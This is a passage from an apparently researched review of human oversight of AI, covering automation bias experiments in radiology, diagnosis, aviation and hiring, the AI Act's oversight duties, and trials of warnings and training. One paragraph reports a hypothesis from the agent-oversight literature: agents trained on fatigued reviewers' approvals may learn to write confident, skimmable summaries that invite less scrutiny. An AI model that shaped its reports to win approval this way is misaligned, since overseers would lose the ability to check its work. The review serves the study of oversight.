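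A person who checks an AI's output has a similar task, but she sees the AI's answer before or while she looks. Experiments on wrong AI advice test whether seeing that answer makes her miss more errors.

### The practice that automation takes away

Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation reduces operators' sensitivity, which signal detection theory treats as given. The operators she described ran industrial processes such as chemical plants, and automation left them to monitor the system and take over when it failed. They needed manual skill to take over and knowledge of the process to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly with a few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects. These skills fade without use, so years of monitoring may turn an experienced operator into an inexperienced one.

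Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, and that their successors will lack that practice. Because operators step in mostly when something unusual has happened, they need more skill than average when their own is at its lowest. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

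The argument that overseers lose skill through lack of practice applies to some more than others. A radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the AI's marks still practises reading scans every day, while one who mainly inspects the marked regions practises a different skill. Only measurements can show how fast people lose skill, and most of these come from medicine and aviation.

### Four conditions and the duties that match them

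An overseer needs more than ability. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has the means to intervene (causal power), access to the relevant facts, self-control, and the wish to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The table follows the paper's comparison of these four conditions with the AI Act and adds the gaps.

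| Condition | Matching duty in the AI Act | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Article 14(4): override and stop; Article 26(2): authority | How long she has to act |
| Access to the relevant facts | Article 14(4): understand limits, interpret output; Article 26(2): competence and training | Article 14(4) never mentions the system's input |
| Self-control | Article 14(4): awareness of automation bias; perhaps "support" in Article 26(2) | Fatigue, boredom and length of shift |
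| Fitting intentions | Little direct equivalent | Conflicting roles and targets |

The last row is the most difficult for a legislator to address. Sterz and colleagues observe that the Act regulates conduct and pays little attention to motives, though its penalties encourage compliance. But those fines fall on providers and deployers, so they affect the overseer only through her employer's response. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must correct unfair rankings and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. An employer could solve this by giving the two duties to different people, a change that no training course can make.

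This scheme treats boredom as a loss of self-control. If supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the fault lies in the job. Knowing this helps an employer or inspector decide whether to retrain the supervisor or redesign her shift.

The scheme is a weak test of competence, though, because it requires "sufficient" knowledge and leaves the amount to context. An overseer with a sensitivity of 2 might seem to know enough, but by the calculation above she would rationally miss nine errors in ten. The four conditions help explain why oversight failed, but they do not specify what catch rate would count as success.

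### Who benefits from having an overseer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents. He found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and that the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), one of Green's cases, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useful only if it changes sentences, in which case it must be good enough to do so. In another of his cases, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although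 he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Some evidence supports the worry about false security. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human takes part, and much weaker evidence that the human improves the results. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call using "human in the loop" as a selling point *Humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing.

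Green's claim about ability is more open to doubt. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people did catch errors, and Green himself mentions one in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many wrong risk scores. He also accepts that some designs help, such as making people decide before they see the AI's answer.

A common argument is that a weaker judge cannot correct a stronger one. In-Mind asks how doctors who are right 80% of the time could recognise the errors of an AI that is right 90% of the time. Suppose a doctor and the AI each judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 260, and the doctor is right in 80 of those. If she overrides the AI at every disagreement, she doubles the errors from 100 to 200. She can still reduce them below 100 if she overrides only when she is unusually sure and her confidence is a good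 guide to her accuracy. She therefore needs a high threshold for overriding, and an employer who presses her to override more often will cause more errors.

Green also argues that even perfect oversight would make uses he considers unjust, such as police facial recognition, seem respectable. Better overseers could not resolve this objection, because it is to the system itself and they can only correct its outputs. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that the staff who will oversee it can do so effectively, and then submit the evidence for public approval. The first requirement would suit hospitals and banks as well as governments, and current laws do not include it.

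Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off pumps that the safety system had started. Newspapers reported human error, although managers had known for weeks about the filter trouble that began the sequence.

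Elish concedes that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. She writes about public blame, mainly in America, not legal liability. A few famous accidents cannot show how often overseers take the blame unfairly. On paper, the AI Act works against such blame by putting its duties on organisations. Sterz and colleagues offer a way to tell fair blame from unfair. They hold that a person is morally responsible only if she had causal power, knowledge and self-control, and the operators at Three Mile Island lacked the knowledge.

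Blame and effort also affect how readily overseers override an AI. Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer who must write a report after each override, but not after each acceptance, has a reason to let doubtful outputs through. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Bias in the Loop* that reviewers accepted more of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took more work. Naming someone as responsible is also not enough to make them feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less causally connected to its crash.

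### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, combine these problems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users who approve one request after another stop looking closely. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and over time become less familiar with the work they are meant to judge.

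Mitchell and colleagues' most original point is that training agents on human approvals could weaken oversight. Developers use approvals as a sign of success. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, an agent trained on those approvals may learn to write confident, skimmable summaries, which the next reviewer then checks even less carefully. They describe this loop as a possibility and do not measure it. Much of their evidence on declining judgement comes from other uses of AI, including essay writing, and from developers' own accounts.

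They answer three objections: that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, that better explanations will solve the problem, and that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. On the first, they reply that a search engine returns pages to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise while they are under way. On the second, they say that explanations will help but cannot cure fatigue, and that people seldom read them closely. On the third, they reply that laws require oversight now, and that a model trained on human preferences inherits the weaknesses of the people who supplied them. The first reply is the most persuasive, though it applies less to an agent whose work someone can review in one batch and undo.

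Their remedies include planted errors, rotation, regular work without AI, and ensuring that the person who approves does not profit from approval. They recommend combining several, and note that breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when the overseer's judgement has worsened.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* starts from the same difficulty and accepts that people cannot approve every action. It proposes human decisions at set points, chosen by risk and reversibility, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. This saves attention for the decisions that matter. But the more reliable an agent is, the rarer its errors are and the easier they are to miss. And if an agent is judged reliable because people approved its past actions, that judgment will rest partly on careless reviews.

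Theory can help distinguish two kinds of decline, though it cannot establish how sensitive real overseers are or whether a course makes them more so. Suppose Overseer A's catch rate falls from 60% to 40% over a year. If she has become less suspicious, her wrongful override rate will also fall, from 4% to about 1%, and reminding her of the harm a missed error can do may be enough to restore her catch rate. If she has lost skill but kept the same threshold, her wrongful override rate will stay at 4%, and she needs practice. Her total override rate drops in both cases, so an employer who tracks only that rate will not know which remedy she needs.

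## Experiments on noticing wrong AI output

Theory predicts that overseers will miss many rare errors, but experiments are needed to show how many they miss when an AI gives them a wrong answer. Since the 1990s, researchers have deliberately shown people wrong output, first in flight simulators and later mostly in medicine.

### An AI that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI gave its own answer for each recording. The physicians had read that it was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, then on 50%, and finally on none. In the last block, the researchers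 also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction.

With the AI's advice, the physicians classified 81% of recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Half of them recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and those first judgements stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the physicians had not become worse at listening. With the advice, they did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians judging unaided.

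Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and only two answers were possible, so the physicians' 58% accuracy is also the rate at which they caught the AI's errors. Random guessing would have caught 50% of them. In the first block, the AI got nine of ten recordings right and the physicians averaged about eight, so the physicians must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one error.

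Only six of the 48 physicians said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had. Anyone who had fully understood the last block could have scored 100% by reversing every answer.

The physicians lost confidence in themselves before they lost trust in the AI. By the third block, they were clearly less confident in their first judgements, although those judgements were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who disagreed with a supposedly excellent system blamed themselves.

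Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes a person think a case through, and is one of the designs Green (2021) favours. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, physicians who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap is about 1.7 standard errors, calculated from the published standard deviations, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The experiment does show that writing down an answer gives little protection if the person then abandons it. Judging first may still be worthwhile because it keeps people in practice and creates the record needed to tell whether an AI misled them.

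The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, but it is unlikely to be the main cause because the first judgements stayed steady. A real malfunction might also be subtler than one that ends in total failure. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers may be better able than a busy physician to detect a malfunction, because they can track an AI's results across many patients. This supports taking the deployer's duty to monitor the system as seriously as its duty to appoint an overseer.

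Feedback did not protect doctors from an AI's errors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). In the first experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 invented patients, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The drug's true effectiveness was therefore 50 for everyone, on a scale from 0 to 100.

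The doctors rated the treatment at 51 for patients with the "less sensitive" label, which is almost exactly right, and at 70 for the others. A likely reason is that they treated 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients, so a typical doctor saw only about three of those 30 go untreated and had little to compare the recoveries with. Many overseers also lack this comparison. For example, a bank that follows an AI's advice to refuse a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

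### Experience and explanations

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects people from wrong advice. They had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the published percentages to those 40 mammograms.

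| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Errors in 40 mammograms (suggestions alone: 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% | 15 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% | 14 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% | 11 or 12 |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but they still missed over half of the wrong suggestions and were barely more accurate than the suggestions alone. Inexperienced radiologists were especially inclined to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could mean needless follow-up and worry for the patient.

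In a small experiment on brain scans, false alarms from AI misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

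Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report an even larger gap between trainees and fully trained clinicians. When the AI was wrong about whether a child had autism, trainees were never right and fully trained clinicians were right two thirds of the time. But only about ten decisions in the study involved a wrong suggestion, so these figures are weak evidence by themselves. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience. On balance, the evidence favours reading "competence" in Article 26(2) of the AI Act as skill at the underlying task, and not just familiarity with the software.

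The other common remedy is to explain the AI's output to the person checking it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard AI model and three with a deliberately biased model. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

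The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore reduced the loss from the biased models by 2.3 points, after rounding, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit.

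Heatmaps that explain an AI's diagnoses give an overseer one more thing to interpret. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician had to notice the highlighted feature, realise that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia, and then distrust the diagnosis.

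Oversight helps only if the overseer looks, which researchers can check by tracking her eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had missed them. Readers also looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed a cancer, so they missed more cancers at least partly because they searched less.

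### How many errors the AI causes

To find out how many errors the AI causes, researchers must compare people who use it with people who judge the same cases without it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who first studied automation bias, made this comparison early on.

An omission error is overlooking a problem that an automated aid did not flag, and a commission error is following the aid's wrong advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students "fly" a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students who relied on the instruments alone responded far better to the events that tested for these errors. A report on Skitka's work for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, concludes that the aid itself caused the omission errors, because people without it did not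 miss the same events. The report also says that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly.

Students in a basic simulator might just be poor pilots, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights that offered chances for both kinds of error. In one event, the system falsely reported an engine fire, and some pilots later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared, which the researchers called "phantom memory". These false memories are a reason to be careful with any study that relies on overseers' own accounts of why they agreed with a machine.

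In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians examine 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with a real AI and once without, two weeks apart. This is a different experiment from the one with 12 radiologists and a simulated AI in the earlier table. Accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. Of the 290 errors that clinicians made with the AI, 132 (45.5%) were on cases they had judged correctly without it but now got wrong by agreeing with it.

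The AI corrected 833 wrong judgements, six times the number of correct ones it turned wrong. The published proportions also show how well the clinicians did on scans the AI got right and on scans it got wrong.

| | Share of readings | Clinicians correct without AI | Clinicians correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| AI wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |
| All scans | 100% | 87% | 96% |

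The clinicians caught two thirds of the AI's errors and rejected fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses. The clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. In signal detection terms, the clinicians' sensitivity was about 2.9, twice that of the endoscopists in the earlier table. The clinicians had the patient's history and physical examination as well as the scan, and the AI displayed its confidence in each diagnosis.

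Even the 132 cases probably overstate the AI's influence. About 60 readings changed in the opposite direction, from wrong to right, although the AI was wrong. Clinicians evidently sometimes change their minds between two readings for reasons other than the AI's advice, so some of the 132 readings would have changed without it.

Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI completely, particularly when its confidence was low. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. They knew that the AI could be wrong but did not recognise its effect on themselves, so the awareness that Article 14 requires may be hard to achieve.

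Wang and colleagues proposed hiding the AI's answer when it is most likely to mislead, which in their data was when its output fell in the middle of its range. They estimated that hiding 16 of the 200 answers would cut misled judgements from 132 to 77 and lose only 27 of the 833 corrections. Total errors would fall by 9%, from 290 to 265. The estimate is probably optimistic, because they chose the range and calculated the benefit from the same data and did not run the test again. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, have since explored a similar strategy, out of concern that an AI may be less accurate for some groups of patients. The idea is attractive because it does not depend on the overseer's vigilance, but it offers no protection against errors the AI makes confidently.

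An experiment with simulated consultations shows why studies of overreliance need an unaided comparison. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors questioned computer-simulated patients by voice, with or without an AI that suggested diagnoses. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who never saw it. The cases were hard, and doctors and AI tended to make the same mistake, so the 56% figure alone would overstate overreliance. The AI's influence might explain the 17-point difference, but the study was too small to exclude chance (P = 0.09).

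The AI also helped. Doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the correct one in 75% of consultations, up from 62%. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the system, but the judges who marked the diagnoses did not know which doctors had used it.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

An AI's advice can also be wrong in a way that no single case reveals. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers correct discrimination by an AI. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some used a generic AI that discriminated, and others used one the researchers had programmed to be fair.

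In this experiment, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those with the fair AI made less gender-biased choices, although their own biases still affected the outcome.

People who accept good and bad advice equally often have a sensitivity of zero. The two systems may have given the same advice about many applicants, so this result does not show that these professionals cannot recognise discrimination. Urging them to be more suspicious would not help, because they would also reject more fair advice. A bank or employer would do better to test the system for bias before using it, and to show overseers how its recommendations differ between groups.

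### How the designs bias the results

Most of these experiments differ from ordinary work in ways that affect the results, though not all in the same direction.

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most deployed systems. That should make participants more suspicious, so the catch rates may be too high for a workplace where errors are rare. The experiments also exaggerate the total harm, because wrong advice affects many more cases than it would in practice. If Jabbour's results are adjusted for this, clinicians would be better off with an AI than without it as long as fewer than about one patient in five received advice from a biased model and the rest received advice from the standard one.

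Real AI systems can also have high error rates. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a real AI that had performed well in the laboratory but got only 12 of 21 hospital X-ray examinations right. Its feedback improved the accuracy of the 94 participating radiographers and students, except when the feedback was wrong and, for students, when the patient had an injury or disease. A hospital that installs an AI without testing it on its own patients may see an error rate closer to those in the experiments than it expects.

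Some researchers also build up participants' trust in the AI before it makes mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI was 96% accurate. Participants probably catch fewer errors this way than they would with an AI that has no track record, but an overseer who has seen a tool succeed for months may trust it just as much.

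Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested how stated accuracy affects people's use of AI advice. They asked 94 people, recruited through universities, whether pairs of photographs showed the same face. The AI was right about 93% of the time, but participants read that it was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Compared with the 95% label, the 70% label raised the odds of a correct decision by about 44% when the AI was wrong and lowered them by 17% when it was right. The 70% label made people more suspicious without making them better at recognising errors. Because about 93% of the AI's answers were right, the loss outweighed the gain. A vendor's accuracy claim can change how an overseer behaves, so hospitals should check such claims on their own cases.

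Simulated errors may be easier to catch than real ones. A researcher can attach a wrong answer to an easy case, whereas a real AI tends to fail on cases that people also find hard. In Wang's study, clinicians working unaided were right on 88% of the scans that the AI got right but only 77% of those it got wrong. Experiments that spread errors evenly over easy and hard cases therefore tend to overstate how often people catch real errors. But an invented error can be harder to resist than a real one if researchers choose it to look plausible.

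No patient suffers if a volunteer is careless, so participants may try less hard than they would at work. But they also know they are being studied, and they usually work in a quiet room on one task at a time, which may help them notice more errors. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, time pressure and competing demands to make oversight harder in a real clinic. These experiments cannot show which influence is stronger.

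The most serious weakness is the lack of a comparison with radiologists working without AI, which Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged. The direction of the bias is clearer here. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones. This gap overstates the damage done by the AI, because some of it is the benefit of good advice and some may come from harder cases.

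In Wang's data, clinicians using the AI were right on 99% of the scans that the AI got right and 67% of those it got wrong, a gap of 32 points. About 11 of these points came from the AI's help on the scans it got right, another 11 from the greater difficulty of the scans it got wrong, and only 10 from its wrong advice. A study without an unaided group would have reported all 32 points as harm, about three times the true figure. The proportions will differ elsewhere, so dividing Dratsch's result by three would not give a reliable estimate, but the true effect is probably well below 60 points.

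### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), for several years the standard reference on this question, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. The combination also did worse on making decisions than on creating content.

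Researchers still cite that analysis for opposite conclusions. Schlicker and colleagues use it to show that people can worsen the performance of a good AI, while Vinas and colleagues list it among the evidence that people and AI achieve more together than either does alone. The average result supports Schlicker and colleagues, though the analysis did find cases where the combination outperformed both.

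The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and newer ones outperform people at many more tasks. The pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found implies that this should make it harder for a person to add anything. Their 2026 analysis of generative AI is consistent with that, as people working with AI again did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites another recent meta-analysis, on work with language models, which found possible but very uncertain benefits that depended on the task. Kokje and colleagues note that people with AI had not beaten the AI alone in any of the earlier face-matching studies they reviewed.

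People can also fail by using too little of what the AI offers. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Training overseers only to resist wrong output would not narrow the gap between the model alone and the physicians using it, and might widen it.

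AI assistance can still work in practice. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews, of about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening, compared AI-supported reading with the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds did not increase, which suggests that the AI did not cause readers to miss more cancers. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors using AI found a precancerous growth in 55% of patients, compared with 40% without it.

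These trials used real AI systems with their normal error rates, so they are much better evidence on whether to introduce such a tool than the laboratory experiments are. They are weaker evidence on oversight, because neither compared the doctors with the AI working alone. Wang's experiment allows that comparison, and the clinicians using the AI did better than the AI alone. This may be because they had access to the patient's history and examination, which suggests that employers should give overseers information the AI does not have.

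## Trials of training and of tests with planted errors

Laws that require training assume that it helps people catch an AI's errors. Qazi and colleagues came close to testing this assumption in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations.

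Physicians offered sound ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those offered flawed recommendations in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. Because these averages cover all six cases, the harm in the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. If the errors did not affect the other three, physicians offered a wrong recommendation still put the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of these physicians were right without having seen the error.

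The training did not remove the harm, but it may have reduced it. The trial did not include untrained physicians, so we don't know whether they would have lost more than the 14 points that trained physicians lost.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, and that the goal should be calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the advice is. To test the first claim, researchers would have to give a third group the same errors and attribute them to a colleague or a textbook. Wrong advice harms the patient either way, but the result would matter for training. If physicians defer to any plausible advice, a course about AI addresses the wrong weakness, and practice in checking a diagnosis against the evidence might help more.

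A companion trial supports the second point, that less trust is not always better. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians who had all trained in using language models diagnosed up to six cases, with or without access to one. Those with access scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%, in about the same time per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even after training they missed part of its benefit. A course that only made them more suspicious could have lowered their scores further.

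Both groups in the companion trial had received AI education, so the trial measured the value of access to a language model, not the value of training. Its report nevertheless concludes that AI education is critically needed. A trial with four groups would separate the value of training from that of access by giving either sound or flawed advice to trained and untrained physicians. It would show whether training leads physicians to catch more of the flawed advice, and whether it also leads them to override more of the sound advice.

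Medical students showed a similar mix of benefit and harm after a shorter course. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than did students whose accuracy had not changed, so they apparently noticed its influence but not whether it helped them. This study had no untrained group either.

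### Warnings, prompts and traffic lights

A warning is the simplest kind of training, and the closest to the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. In the first, 175 university students classified 60 tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each sample, and it was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells and right on the other 50. Some students read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The rates in the table are calculated from the published error rates.

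| What students read | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Students' later estimate of the AI's error rate (true rate: 17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 87% | 1.6% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 80% | 1.2% | 35% |
| Nothing | 71% | 1.0% | 22% |

The warning raised the catch rate by 16 points with almost no increase in wrongful overrides. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the warned and uninformed students differed clearly only on the later half of the misleading samples. Stating the accuracy as "20% wrong" rather than "80% correct" may not matter much, since the difference in results could be due to chance.

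Students who had read nothing estimated the AI's error rate most accurately but caught the fewest errors. Knowing how often a system fails is evidently not enough for a person to recognize individual failures.

In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also reduced the number of students who kept repeating the AI's mistake after the AI was switched off. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. The warning again gave some protection, but students with AI still made more errors than those without it.

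The warning probably did little harm because the task was easy. These students could sort the samples well on their own, so extra suspicion rarely led them to reject a correct answer. When Kokje and colleagues told people that a good face-matching AI was only 70% accurate, the extra suspicion did more harm than good. A warning therefore suits an overseer who is better than the AI at the task, and may backfire with one who is worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The newer results are compatible with this, since the warnings reduced the bias without preventing it.

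Another approach is to interrupt people with questions just before they decide. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 undergraduates 24 multiple-choice problems in logic, data and the credibility of claims. Two thirds of the students could discuss each problem with ChatGPT after giving a first answer. Half of those also had to answer three questions before finalising their choice: what their own reason was, which part of the AI's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and what would make them reject its recommendation. Students who answered these questions accepted 39.7% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 62.4% for those who used ChatGPT without them. The questions added about 18 seconds, or a fifth, to the time spent on each problem.

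Final accuracy rose much less, from 72.4% to 75.1%. About eight of the 24 problems came with wrong advice, so the average student accepted roughly three wrong answers instead of five, but got less than one extra problem right. Each problem had four options, so a student could reject ChatGPT's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one.

Some of Ren's published figures also contradict each other. Students without the three questions could have reached 72.4% accuracy only if their final answers matched ChatGPT's in at least about 81% of problems, given how often ChatGPT was wrong and how often they followed it. Ren reports that the answers matched in 59%. The other group's figures conflict in the same way. Until someone reconciles these figures, the experiment is weak evidence that reflection helps, and it can't show how much.

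General warnings and questions leave overseers to work out which outputs are wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether hints would help. They randomly divided 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light, produced by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

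The trial changed two things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights. The lights are the more likely cause, because they gave physicians information about the individual case. In signal detection terms, this could raise the physicians' sensitivity, whereas a general warning mainly moves their threshold. The lights may work less well in a hospital, because other models can often spot an error that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer but may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. The light would then be green even though the answer was wrong.

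### Practice on actual failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with the same warning plus practice, a comparison that most of the newer trials lack. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. All the students first learned to find faults by hand and were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly during training. For the other half, it failed to report two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected the faults.

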